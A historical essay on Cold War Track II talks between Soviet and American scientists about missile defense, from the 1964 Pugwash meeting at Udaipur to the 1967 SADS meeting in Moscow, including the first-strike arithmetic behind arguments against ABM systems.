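# Soviet and American scientists' talks on missile defense, from Pugwash to the Strategic Defense Initiative

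## Missile defense, first strikes and the scientists' meetings

From the early 1960s until the end of the Cold War, Soviet and American scientists met outside official diplomacy to talk about nuclear weapons, and they repeatedly discussed missile defense. They met at the Pugwash conferences, in a smaller bilateral group that grew out of Pugwash, at the Dartmouth Conferences and, in the 1980s, through a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. During those decades the two governments began building missile defenses, limited them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, and quarreled over them again after President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense research program, in 1983. It is hard to establish how far the scientists influenced these events, partly because they met in private.

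Much of what the scientists argued about rests on the counterintuitive idea that a weapon that can only shoot down other weapons can make both sides less safe.

### How an ABM system works

An ABM system is a set of radars and interceptors meant to destroy incoming ballistic missiles or their warheads. It has to detect an object, determine whether it is a warhead, calculate its path and get an interceptor to it. Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, explained to the allies in *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council* (1967) that all of this has to happen within minutes.

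The American system he described, Nike-X, had two layers of interceptor missiles, both armed with nuclear warheads. Long-range radars would detect the attack far out, and a large missile called Spartan would intercept it above the atmosphere, at altitudes of up to 280 nautical miles. Sprint, a small and very fast missile that could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, would intercept whatever got past Spartan. Because of Spartan's reach, one battery could protect a large area, while Sprint, with a range of about 25 miles, could protect only what was close to its launchers.

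An attacker has two cheap ways to make this harder. One is to release decoys and other objects that confuse radar. An article in Scientific American divided a missile's flight into phases: the booster carries the payload above the atmosphere, a maneuvering "bus" releases the warheads, they coast through space, and they re-enter the air. The bus can also release chaff, which is radar-reflecting wire, and balloons that are empty or contain decoys or warheads. Space has no air to slow the light objects, so a balloon keeps pace with a much heavier warhead. Time's *The ABM* said that radar can readily pick out the real warheads only after re-entry. The defender can therefore waste Spartans on balloons, or wait and rely on Sprint, which has only seconds to intercept and protects only a small area.

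The other way to defeat a missile defense is to send more warheads. In the late 1960s both countries were working on MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a separate target. The attacker pays for one missile, but the defender needs an interceptor for every warhead on it. The United States had already dropped an earlier design, Nike-Zeus, because it could not handle a large attack. It could track only one target and one interceptor at a time, according to *NIKE-X System*, a chapter of Bell Laboratories' history of the program. Its designers had expected a light attack. Around 1960 American planners concluded that the Soviet Union might be able to mount a heavy one by the early 1970s, so the United States turned to Nike-X, whose radars could handle many objects at once.

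A missile defense can still be useful, but how well it works depends heavily on how many warheads arrive, and that number depends on which side fired first.

### Why a shield can look like part of an attack

Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, pointed out in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967) that "first strike" could mean simply using nuclear weapons first, but that strategists normally use it to mean an attack intended to destroy so much of the rival's nuclear force that its retaliation would be bearable. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. As a rough measure of such force, McNamara said that 400 warheads of about a megaton each, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry.

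If both countries have a second-strike capability and expect to keep it, neither has much reason to attack. Strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by building more weapons (arms-race stability).

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a first strike would destroy 90% of the victim's. One side builds a defense that can stop 100 warheads. If its rival attacks with all 1,000 warheads, 900 get through and the defense is nearly useless. But if the side with the defense strikes first, its rival has only 100 warheads left to fire back, and the defense can stop them all.

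The victim can work out what it needs to restore the threat. The number of warheads that land in retaliation is the number that survive minus the number the shield can stop. To land 100 it needs 200 survivors, and if only one warhead in ten survives, it must deploy 2,000:

0.1 × 2,000 − 100 = 100

A shield that can stop 100 warheads has therefore led the rival to build 1,000 new ones. The side with the shield, which may have thought of its interceptors as purely protective, now sees the rival's arsenal double, and it will need many more warheads of its own if it still wants to be able to destroy 90% of that arsenal. Besides driving this arms race, the shield makes a crisis more dangerous, because the country without it knows its missiles are useful only before they are hit. If that country comes to believe an attack is coming, it has a strong reason to launch while it still has 1,000.

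This result depends heavily on the assumption that the first strike destroys 90% of the victim's warheads. If half survived, 500 would be launched, 400 would land, and the shield would hardly matter. The victim can also respond by making its weapons harder to hit. If 20% survive instead of 10%, the original 1,000 warheads are again enough to land 100. This is one reason both countries put missiles in submarines. In 1967 McNamara counted 656 American missile launchers on 41 submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any given time.

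American officials disagreed about how much of the danger was real. Cleveland told the allies that a first strike combined with defenses would reduce a country's casualties more than either could alone, as in the example. But he said neither side would be tempted to strike first, because no foreseeable defense was good enough and enough weapons would survive in any case. By his account, Washington worried more about the Soviet reaction. The Soviet Union could answer an American system with more missiles, better decoys, other kinds of delivery vehicle, better-protected forces or a bigger defense of its own, and he was "virtually certain" that it would do something of the kind. Both sides would spend tens of billions and end up in the same standoff at a higher level. McNamara made the same point publicly that September, calling it the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon," according to the University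 of Toronto's *18 September 1967*.

But a defense planner cannot assume that the other side's calculations have led to the same reassuring conclusion. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara observed that the Soviets seemed to view American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as the Americans viewed Soviet forces. Someone who already suspects that a rival's missiles are meant for a first strike is likely to see missile defense as what the rival still needs to carry one out.

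The simpler opposing argument is that a government able to protect its people from nuclear warheads should do so, since interceptors don't attack cities. It seems wrong for a country to leave itself undefended on purpose so that its enemy can be confident of being able to kill tens of millions of its citizens. The biochemist Paul Doty, who favored limiting defenses, conceded in 1967 that mutual deterrence was an "unpleasant code by which to live" (quoted in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War*, 2021). The PIR Center, a Russian research institute, summarized the Soviet position at the time as holding that defense is moral and offense immoral (2024).

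Many Americans also favored missile defense. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1966), which advises the Pentagon, judged that if the budget forced a choice, money for an ABM system might buy "substantially more deterrence" than major further upgrades to the offensive force. Others wanted only a thin defense, a small system meant to stop an accidental launch or an attack by a minor nuclear power. Cleveland thought the chances of stopping Chinese missiles would be very good for some years. But the shield in the example is also fairly thin, and a planner who expects to retaliate with 100 warheads would not be much reassured to hear that it was meant for another country's missiles.

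### The two programs in the mid-1960s

These systems barely existed when the scientists began to argue about them. The Soviet Union had started to build one around Moscow, and in 1964 it paraded the interceptor, which NATO called Galosh, through the city. Cleveland described Galosh as roughly comparable to Spartan, though less advanced. In May 1966 a White House aide, Spurgeon Keeny, reported that a handful of missiles with chaff and decoys could probably overwhelm the Soviet system. It later emerged that the system of the late 1960s could cope with only six or seven incoming missiles, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). The United States was developing Nike-X but had not decided to deploy it. Sprint's flight tests began only in November 1965, and by March 1967 there had been one complete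 success, two partial successes and three failures. Spartan was still being designed. Estimates of the deployment cost ranged from about $4 billion to $40 billion.

The Soviet Union was also building a second system at several sites away from Moscow, and American analysts could not at first tell whether it was for use against missiles or aircraft. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted Nike-X, cited the second system as evidence of hostile intent and a reason to go ahead. McNamara doubted that Nike-X would work, be worth the money or strengthen deterrence, and he held out against it. Better intelligence eventually showed that the Soviet system was weak and no major threat to American retaliation. For a while, then, a Soviet program probably meant for shooting down bombers helped make the case for an American missile defense. The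 arithmetic of action and reaction leaves out cases like this, in which one side responds to something the other is not doing, and conversation between the two sides might, in principle, clear up such a mistake.

### The meetings

The scientists' meetings were Track II dialogues, which are policy talks between non-officials from rival states. Talks that officials also attend are usually called Track 1.5. The distinction was often unclear because many of the non-officials had worked for their governments or still advised them.

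The Pugwash meetings, the first of the scientists' talks, began with a manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell made public in July 1955. The manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein shortly before his death and by nine others, warned of the hydrogen bomb and asked scientists to meet and discuss what to do about it. Cyrus Eaton, an Ohio businessman, offered to pay for the meeting if it was held in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. According to *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat 2001), twenty-two scientists from ten countries came in July 1957. Joseph Rotblat, one of the organizers and a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, had thought it more likely than not that the meeting would break up in disagreement, but the participants set up a committee to organize more meetings.

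After that, people came by invitation only and as individuals, though they were still not far from power. The Soviet Academy of Sciences used its influence to send its best scientists. Rotblat, speaking fondly of his own organization, remembered several of them as people who spoke their minds and also carried weight with Soviet decision-makers. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, note that the leadership also looked for Western scientists with establishment ties where it could, partly to answer the charge that Pugwash was a communist front and partly because such people could carry ideas quietly back to their governments.

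The Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, or SADS, was smaller and even closer to officials. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, calls it a "bilateral offshoot of Pugwash." The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society near Boston, had been trying to organize such a group since 1961. In 1963 Doty, a Harvard professor who had been at the first Pugwash meeting, took over as chairman, and the Ford Foundation provided the money. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured that academy's cooperation. The first joint meeting was held off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, and anti-missile systems were already on the agenda, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, the guide to the group's archive. The last meeting was in Moscow in 1975.

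Both delegations in SADS had close ties to their governments. In a letter to McNamara, Doty (1967) wrote that his group had always kept Washington closely informed and had benefited from official briefings. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, on the American side. On the Soviet side, it lists a deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw arms production, and a colonel general of the General Staff among the observers. Because Soviet officials attended, the meeting was, strictly speaking, Track 1.5 diplomacy.

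The Dartmouth Conferences, which began in 1960 and took their name from the American college that hosted the first, brought together prominent citizens of both countries. Scientists were only some of them, so the talk ranged well beyond weapons. The Committee on International Security and Arms Control, CISAC, was a specialist body by comparison. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on scientific questions, formed it in 1980, and it met regularly with Soviet scientists. (SADS had an official name that also shortened to CISAC. The two are different bodies, and here CISAC always means the later one.)

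### Positions and fears

Rotblat thought that privacy and the rule that everyone spoke only for themselves allowed an exchange of ideas that was rare in official negotiations. In one example he recounted, the Soviet government was planning a world disarmament congress in Moscow in 1960, and Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, formally asked the Pugwash committee to send delegates. Rotblat objected that the congress was a propaganda exercise and would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. Afterwards Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal.

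Topchiev could voice his own worry, as opposed to his government's position, only after the meeting was over. The gap between official positions and private worries is wider on missile defense. A Soviet delegate might fear that an American shield would stop whatever Soviet missiles survived a first strike. Saying so in negotiations would mean admitting that most of those missiles might not survive. It would also tell the Americans that their shield was worth having and that they could demand large concessions for giving it up. It is much safer for the delegate to say that defensive weapons are legitimate, or that offensive missiles must be dealt with first, because neither position reveals which Soviet forces are vulnerable. American delegates had the same incentives. Two governments can exchange such positions for years without either learning what the other fears.

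A physicist talking to another physicist over dinner can present the fear as a technical problem or a personal opinion, and his government can disown it if necessary. But the listener cannot be sure whether he has heard the government's real anxiety, one scientist's view, or a line that somebody in Moscow or Washington wanted passed along. Doty admitted this to McNamara, writing that his group could not be sure how its channel connected to Soviet decision-makers. Millionshchikov's side was more confident. According to a 1972 Soviet assessment, which Evangelista found in Millionshchikov's papers, Pugwash was valuable because its participants knew the problems well and could unofficially inform the government bodies that dealt with them. The assessment was a report to the presidium of the Soviet Academy of Sciences on fifteen years of Pugwash, an occasion for presenting the meetings favorably.

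Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) observe in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that the effects of an informal channel are difficult for historians to assess, and that many of the relevant records remain classified. They say Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, but only that it may have influenced policy directly.

It is easier to show that the Soviets heard the argument against missile defense than that it persuaded them. Cleveland told the NATO allies that by March 1967 Soviet officials and scholars had been hearing for some years, at Pugwash and elsewhere, that ABM systems could be destabilizing. He said they had understood the case "well enough to publish rebuttals."

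## The Pugwash meeting at Udaipur, 1964

American scientists first made that case to their Soviet colleagues in January 1964 at Udaipur, in northwestern India. Pugwash held its twelfth conference there from January 27 to February 1, with 56 participants and ten observers from 25 countries, according to its April newsletter (Pugwash 1964). Much of the program dealt with science and aid for poor countries. The conference's public statement covered military budgets, the spread of nuclear weapons and the idea of keeping a small deterrent force during disarmament, but did not mention missile defense. Participants argued about missile defense while discussing a conference paper, and again at breakfast the next morning.

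Historians usually credit the paper to Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann. Ruina had recently run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Gell-Mann was a theoretical physicist whose article proposing quarks was published that week. In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, one of the recollections he recorded in 1997, Gell-Mann named a third author, Carl Kaysen, who had just left his White House post as deputy to the national security adviser. Udaipur was the only Pugwash meeting Gell-Mann attended. In *Pugwash meeting in India*, he said that people had once suspected participants of leftist sympathies, but that by 1964 current and recently departed American officials were also attending and trying out proposals that governments later discussed.

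### The argument against defending cities

One summer, around 1962, Gell-Mann had worked on a classified study at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, of how defending cities against missiles would affect the strategic balance. He assumed that important people in government would have the clearances to read his report, but he recalled that the secrecy turned out to be a problem and the report had little influence.

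The reasoning, as Gell-Mann explained it in *Woods Hole; working on classified problems*, began with the claim that no such system could seriously protect a population, because an attacker had too many ways to defeat or get around it. In *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, Spencer (1994) recorded Rotblat's summary of the American case, which was that offensive weapons are much cheaper than defensive ones, so an attacker can always saturate a defense. Strategists called this cost comparison the exchange ratio. If a defender has to spend three dollars to offset each dollar the attacker adds, the attacker can offset any defense for a third of what it cost.

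Gell-Mann argued that a defense this leaky would do harm as well as waste money, because planners on the other side could not count on the leaks and would build more weapons. The country with the defense would also be more tempted to strike first, since it might be able to stop whatever missiles the enemy had left. Gell-Mann concluded that both countries would be safer if neither deployed such a system.

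There is some tension in this argument. If a shield is easy to defeat, the forces that survive a first strike should be able to defeat it too, so it would not tempt anyone to strike first. The crisis argument therefore holds only for a shield of middling quality, one that would fail against a thousand warheads but might be good enough against a disorganized hundred. Gell-Mann claimed only that the defense "might possibly" handle the remnant. The arms-race argument requires less, since even a shield that would stop nothing can set off a buildup if the rival overestimates it.

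The paper was about defending cities. Interceptors around a missile base have a different effect, because they help the owner's missiles survive a first strike without protecting its population from retaliation. Gell-Mann considered defenses of missile bases stabilizing.

### Pressure to copy the Soviet Union

The Americans also had a political reason to raise the subject. Soviet leaders had been boasting about missile defense for two years, and their boasts were useful to Americans who wanted a system of their own. The CIA collected examples in a report of February 1967. In February 1962 Marshal Grechko wrote that the Soviet Union had missiles that could destroy any missile in flight, and in July Khrushchev boasted that Soviet interceptors could "hit a fly in outer space."

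According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, Ruina told the Soviets in December 1967 that American opponents of missile defense found it hard to argue that their country should do without one while the Soviet Union might be building one. By then Washington had decided to deploy a thin defense, and Ruina said that Soviet policy and statements had a lot to do with that decision. In 1964 the decision was still open, and if Soviet scientists could persuade their government to hold back, the American opponents would have a much better chance of winning at home.

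The Soviet delegates had some reason to be suspicious. A former Pentagon research chief was asking them to help stop the missile defense system their country had begun building around Moscow, in return for the cancellation of one the United States had not yet decided to build.

### The refusal

Out of courtesy, the Americans showed the paper to the Soviet delegation before circulating it. At breakfast the next morning, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the delegation, recalled Niels Bohr's remark that a correct theory in physics now had to be crazy. He said the American paper amply met that requirement because it was "completely crazy."

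He said that people in Moscow recognized him from his pictures and asked what Soviet scientists could do to protect them from American missiles. He told them they would sleep quietly at night because Soviet scientists would build a system to protect them. Now, he said, the Americans were using exchange ratios from the Rand Corporation to suggest that the country should not defend itself. He said a Soviet government that adopted such a policy would not get a single vote at the next election. The Americans tried not to laugh too loudly. Gell-Mann remembered the rest of the conversation as unproductive.

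The feeling behind the speech was widespread, though the joke about elections made the speech easy to dismiss. Rotblat told Spencer that the Soviets treated the question almost as a simple moral one and wanted to defend their people. The Second World War, which had ended less than nineteen years earlier, had killed some 27 million Soviet citizens. Defenses had worked in that war. Ruina (1986), in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986*, said that defenses had generally been effective before the nuclear age, and mentioned the Battle of Britain.

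That experience was a poor guide to missile defense. An air defense that shoots down a tenth of the bombers on every raid leaves the attacker with about 35% of its fleet after ten raids, which is enough to ruin a bombing campaign. A missile defense that stops nine-tenths of 1,000 nuclear warheads still lets 100 through on the first day. The Americans were asking the Soviet scientists to accept a rule for nuclear war that had not held in the war they survived.

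The Soviets' second objection had more to do with bargaining. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union. That January, at the disarmament conference in Geneva, the Americans had proposed a verified freeze on offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The British science writer John Maddox reported in the July newsletter from Pugwash (1964) that the Soviet response was lukewarm at best. He did not find this very surprising, because from the Soviet point of view a freeze would perpetuate the disparity in strength. A ban on defenses alone would not reduce that disparity either. Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet delegate, recalled in December 1967 that what he had heard at Udaipur was very different from the later American willingness to discuss offense and defense together. Jerome Wiesner replied that in 1964 the Americans were only starting to assess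 what missile defense would do.

By the Americans' own logic, though, the weaker side had more to gain from a ban. Suppose the United States has 1,000 warheads and the Soviet Union 200, and an American first strike destroys 90% of the Soviet force. Twenty warheads survive, and an American shield that can stop twenty would block the entire retaliation. The same shield would do little for Soviet cities. If the Soviets struck first and each of their 200 warheads destroyed one American warhead, the United States could fire back with 800, and 780 would get through. Banning both shields would therefore take little from the Soviet Union and preserve its deterrent. But it would still have only twenty surviving warheads against an enemy with 1,000, and a Soviet planner could reasonably argue that the solution was more missiles rather than a treaty on interceptors.

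Some Soviet officers also wanted missile defense because it could help them succeed in a nuclear war, a reason nobody raised at breakfast. In *The Fundamentals of Antimissile Defense*, published in the top-secret edition of the Soviet defense ministry journal *Military Thought*, Podgornyy (1962) called reliable antimissile defense "one of the most important conditions" for success in such a war. Podgornyy, a colonel general of aviation, was writing for other officers and had no need to reassure foreigners. One article does not establish what the leadership intended, and Millionshchikov may never have seen it. But it would have supported an American's fear that Soviet interceptors were part of a plan for fighting a nuclear war.

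### Talensky's case for defense

Nikolai Talensky, a major general and a regular at Pugwash, made the strongest public statement of the Soviet position. In October 1964 he published *Anti-Missile Systems and Disarmament* in the Moscow journal International Affairs, which also appeared in English. He argued that interceptors are used only against an attack, so a peaceful state that builds them threatens nobody. He also argued that an effective defense makes a state's security depend mainly on its own efforts, rather than on the other side's goodwill, as it does under deterrence alone. Talensky thought that strong retaliatory forces and an effective defense together would make deterrence more stable.

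He had found a weakness in the American position. Mutual deterrence depends on decisions made in the enemy's capital, and if those decisions go wrong, retaliation cannot save the people killed. But his argument holds only if the defense is effective, and the Americans denied that anyone could build an effective one against a superpower. It also assumes that a rival can recognize a peaceful state. An American planner could not tell from Soviet missiles and interceptors whether the Soviet Union meant to wait for an attack.

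Talensky had earlier expressed something close to the American view, writing in an article quoted by Time, "There is no practical way to repulse a nuclear rocket attack." He may have changed his mind as the technology improved, or he may have been defending a policy. Donald Brennan, an American strategist who met him at Pugwash, regarded him as a prominent military publicist but not necessarily an important planner. In *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, Brennan (1963) warned that Talensky's remarks might be political statements calculated to reach American officials, and the same caution applies to an article in a journal meant for foreigners.

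### "Not so crazy"

By the time Talensky's article came out, Millionshchikov had apparently begun to have second thoughts. The evidence for this is vivid but limited.

In June 1964, when SADS held its first joint meeting in Massachusetts, Soviet delegates still said their government was firmly committed to missile defense, according to the CIA's report. Later that summer, Gell-Mann went to a physics conference at Dubna, north of Moscow. He recalled in *Millionshchikov's message to me* that he was working alone in the cafeteria when he saw Millionshchikov going from table to table, looking for someone. Millionshchikov had no part in the conference and did not work on particle physics. He asked whether Gell-Mann remembered the paper in India and what he had said about it. Gell-Mann said he would never forget it. "Well, it's not so crazy," Millionshchikov replied, and he went back to Moscow.

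Gell-Mann concluded that the vice-president of the Soviet Academy had made the trip only to deliver this message, and that somebody had got the American ideas into the Soviet establishment. On that reading, the remark was closer to a signal than a confession. The vice-president may have been speaking for himself, or he may have had permission to tell an American that Moscow was now willing to listen. Either way, "not so crazy" fell short of agreement.

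Rotblat remembered a slower change. He told Spencer that the Americans did not think they had convinced Millionshchikov in India. When the group met again in Venice, Millionshchikov asked for more detail on how defenses would affect the arms race. It was clear to Rotblat that he had already raised the matter with the government and the generals and wanted better arguments to take back to them. Rotblat believed that Millionshchikov was arguing the American position in Moscow while still defending the Soviet one at Pugwash, and that he accepted the American position completely only "a little later." Pugwash had planned its Italian meeting for April 1965, so this account puts his full conversion at least several months after Dubna. The two accounts are compatible if he took the idea seriously in 1964 and came to believe it the following year.

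Rotblat and Gell-Mann were both speaking about thirty years after the events, and both got dates wrong. Rotblat thought the Udaipur meeting was in 1965. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, Gell-Mann dated the summit at Glassboro, New Jersey, to 1965, but it took place in 1967. He also recalled that George Kistiakowsky, once President Eisenhower's science adviser, had followed up on the paper with Doty and Kaysen in talks with fairly high officials. Evangelista, whose book *Unarmed Forces* gathers much of the testimony, relies largely on American memories of this kind, and people who tried to persuade someone are likely to remember that they succeeded. His sources include two scientists who met Millionshchikov before and after he changed his mind and credited informal meetings in between.

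Millionshchikov may also have been less opposed to the American paper than his speech at breakfast suggested. Gell-Mann thought most of the Soviet scientists there were afraid to speak, and Rotblat told Spencer that the KGB kept the Soviet delegations under surveillance. At the first Pugwash meeting, the Soviet interpreter changed what Topchiev had said, and a Russian-speaking American noticed. With the delegation being watched, its head would have had to ridicule the American paper whatever he thought of it. Still, the Soviets' stated position did change. According to a written record from December 1967, the Soviet side, with Millionshchikov in the chair, proposed discussing how to reduce ABM systems and keep them thin.

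The evidence for the role of Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion, is weaker. In what became the standard account, von Hippel (1989) writes in *Arms Control Physics* that American scientists made their case in conversations in 1964, and that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov then helped persuade their government. But no scene like the one at Dubna supports this claim about Artsimovich. The available accounts show that he would have been easy to talk to. Brennan, who met him in 1962, thought him the best Soviet participant he had met in discussions of substance. Brennan tried out an idea on several of the Soviet participants, a lock that would let only a distant headquarters arm a nuclear weapon. Talensky said some clever fellow in the field would get around it. Artsimovich studied the sketch for less than a minute, pointed out that the headquarters would become a very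 attractive target, and took the sketch away in his pocket. Rotblat remembered that Artsimovich did not care what the KGB's men heard him say.

### Soviet doubts before Udaipur

Soviet officers already knew that a large attack would get through. In 1962, the year Khrushchev boasted about hitting a fly in space, Marshal Sokolovsky said that missile defense had been solved in principle, but that missiles used in large numbers were still "practically invulnerable" to existing defenses. *Russia Rejects U.S. Arms Lead*, a newspaper report, quoted General Tolubko of the rocket forces as saying in November 1963 that existing anti-missile systems could not cope with nuclear missile strikes. He was boasting about Soviet missiles, but the same physics applied to American ones.

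These men had accepted the first step of the American argument, that defenses let some missiles through. They did not say that such a defense could be dangerous, and a general who believes only the first step may ask for a better interceptor. The rest of the argument could reach Moscow without Pugwash, since Americans were publishing it. Evangelista found that some Soviet citizens who never attended the meetings came to oppose missile defense by thinking for themselves and reading American arguments, though he considered them unusually independent critics of Soviet policy. Talensky, who knew no English, told his working group in 1962 that the Soviet Union took very seriously American theories about protecting missiles by moving them around. Brennan inferred that someone in Moscow was translating or discussing the American writing on the subject. But he noticed that most of the Soviet participants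 who read English were not really familiar with this writing, so many of them probably first heard the argument against missile defense in conversation with an American.

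## The Moscow meeting of December 1967

The accounts of Millionshchikov's change of mind are memories, most of them recorded decades later. The SADS meeting in Moscow from December 28 to 30, 1967, is better documented. A confidential record of about fifty pages, in the papers of the American sponsor, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, follows the argument speaker by speaker. Americans wrote the record, so the Soviet remarks appear in an American's paraphrase, and one important Soviet participant's name is misspelled throughout. The scanned text has missing or misread letters in nearly every line, so only short phrases are safe to quote.

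The invitation reached Doty that autumn. In his October letter to McNamara, Doty wrote that he had heard that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had cleared the idea. His Soviet contacts had also told him that the official talks Washington wanted probably could not start before the 1968 American presidential election, but that scientists could start private technical talks right away.

On December 5 the American team went to Washington for a briefing. Almost everyone there thought the most useful result of the Moscow meeting would be to bring the Soviets to official talks, according to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). The team left with a list of Soviet weapons to ask about and some answers to give. If the Soviets raised MIRVs, for instance, the Americans could "properly say" that these were a response to uncertainty about Soviet defenses. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official,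 advised them to stop using the word "freeze," which had taken on a bad connotation, and to avoid formal links with the embassy. Much of what the Americans said in Moscow about their fears followed this briefing closely, though they may well have believed all of it.

### The people in the room

Doty led six other Americans. Wiesner, Ruina and Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist, had all held government posts or advised the White House. George Rathjens evaluated weapons systems at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Benjamin Brown was the group's secretary. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, became President Nixon's national security adviser thirteen months later.

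Millionshchikov led ten Soviet participants. They included Artsimovich, the historian Khvostov, the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, the aerospace engineer Anatoly Blagonravov and Georgi Arbatov, who directed a research institute on the United States. Another participant, Alexander Shchukin, whose name the record misspells, was a radio engineer and a lieutenant general. As deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, he probably knew more about Soviet missile defenses than anyone else at the meeting.

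Another group of Soviets sat at the back of the room and said nothing, some staying throughout and others coming and going. The National Security Archive identifies them as, among others, Colonel General Anatoly Gryzlov, who handled disarmament for the General Staff, a second deputy head of the Military-Industrial Commission, a Foreign Ministry official and a KGB colonel attached to the Academy of Sciences. It also identifies a man listed only as Sokolov as Sergei Sokolov, the first deputy defense minister, though this is less certain because the surname is common. The Soviet scientists were therefore speaking to the Americans in front of officials from the army, the arms industry and the KGB.

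### Two agendas

Millionshchikov opened the meeting by saying that the Soviets accepted the American agenda, and then outlined a different one.

The American draft, which did not include Vietnam, was a set of questions about weapons and how each side reacts to them. The first questions covered new technology that might upset the strategic balance, including missile defenses and devices for getting through them. The next covered how each side overreacts to technical uncertainty and misreads the other's intentions. The last covered possible limits, including how far the two countries could go if each relied on its own means of verification.

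The first half of the Soviet agenda covered the strategic situation, ways to freeze nuclear forces and cut them to a "minimum umbrella," and ways to reduce ABM systems and keep them thin. The umbrella was the small number of missiles each side would keep during disarmament, roughly what Wiesner called a minimum deterrent. The second half covered ways to end the Vietnam War, the obstacles to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Soviet-American relations in general.

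The Americans accepted the Soviet version without contesting it, although they had wanted the two sides to compare their worries before discussing remedies. It turned to remedies almost immediately and gave as much space to politics as to weapons.

### Offense and defense together

The Americans made their largest concession in a two-page memorandum that Wiesner brought to Moscow, which the Soviets had already read in translation. At Udaipur the Americans had asked for limits on defenses alone, and the Soviets had refused. Wiesner now accepted that the practical problem was to limit offensive and defensive weapons together.

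He asked his readers to assume that there would be missiles for the next few years, and possibly defenses too. He then asked whether the two countries could find smaller forces that would make both feel at least as secure as the ones they expected to have in about five years. He chose five years because new systems took at least that long to build and install. He set out four courses for the governments: let the arms race continue, limited only by cost; ban defenses and freeze offensive weapons; ban defenses and cut offensive weapons; or limit offensive weapons while allowing a limited defense.

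The memorandum also listed the technical problems, to which Wiesner offered no answers. They were whether it was enough to count missiles or whether size and accuracy also mattered, how to compare a mobile missile with one in a fixed and hardened silo, and whether a deterrent could be defined at all once the other side had a defense.

Ruina explained the Americans' reasoning that each side's offense reacts to the other's defense, so nobody can judge either alone. He said that reducing defenses might slow the arms race indirectly, but only reducing offensive weapons could slow it directly. This position was very different from the one in the paper he had taken to India. That September, the American government had decided to deploy a thin missile defense system of its own, which made it rather awkward to request a complete ban.

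The Soviets were clearly pleased. Khvostov went through the memorandum point by point and chose the fourth course. He also understood Wiesner to mean that a first stage of limits would need no inspection inside either country, and said that in his private opinion this was right. The memorandum had only raised the question of when inspection should come and noted that the Soviets had disliked it in the past. Shchukin called the American concession interesting and hopeful but did not accept the American view of missile defense. He repeated at length the old Soviet argument that improving defenses was right at every level of armament and perfectly moral.

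Millionshchikov's comments are the most puzzling, because Gell-Mann and Rotblat remembered the Americans winning him over by about 1965. In the one detailed record from the time, he recalled hearing Ruina argue in 1964 for a ban on defenses, and said the Soviets had not even thought it necessary to analyze the idea. He said they could not have put it to their public, "let alone to ourselves." He added that his American colleagues had now shifted and that he was very satisfied.

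Perhaps he was speaking for the benefit of the men at the back of the room. His own agenda supports that reading, since he would have had little reason to discuss keeping defenses thin if he thought more defense was always better. The Soviets were also divided. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani's account based largely on Evangelista's research, reports that a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defenses at a conference earlier in 1967, that a military official argued against it, and that the dispute caught the attention of political leaders. The leader of a divided delegation's side could safely praise the Americans for coming closer to the Soviet view, whatever he had been saying in private.

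### What the Americans said they feared

Doty began on the first morning by saying that the balance had looked stable in the early 1960s because the offense could overcome any conceivable defense. He then named four things that had made it less stable: the current Soviet buildup, missiles with multiple warheads, the faster-than-expected growth of the Chinese threat, and improvements in ABM technology that were changing the relative costs of offense and defense. Each side, he said, would still try to protect its ability to retaliate, but would be less confident that it had succeeded and might imagine that the other was planning a first strike.

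Ruina also explained MIRVs as officials had suggested, saying that they were essentially a way to get through a defense and that Soviet ABM work had surely stimulated their development. He then went beyond the briefing notes, acknowledging that a missile with several warheads could do more damage than one with a single warhead and that the other side might therefore see it as a first-strike weapon. This could have been the Soviets' own worst fear, but no Soviet participant took up the point in the recorded discussion.

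Shchukin asked instead whether missile defense had triggered MIRVs. Rathjens said it had, and that the United States had responded, and perhaps overreacted, with a new submarine missile, Poseidon, and new land-based missiles with several warheads. Two days later Blagonravov replied that engineers would go on improving the range, accuracy, destructive power and reliability of missiles whether or not anyone built better defenses. He said defenses could affect how many missiles a country built, but he did not think they drove improvements in quality.

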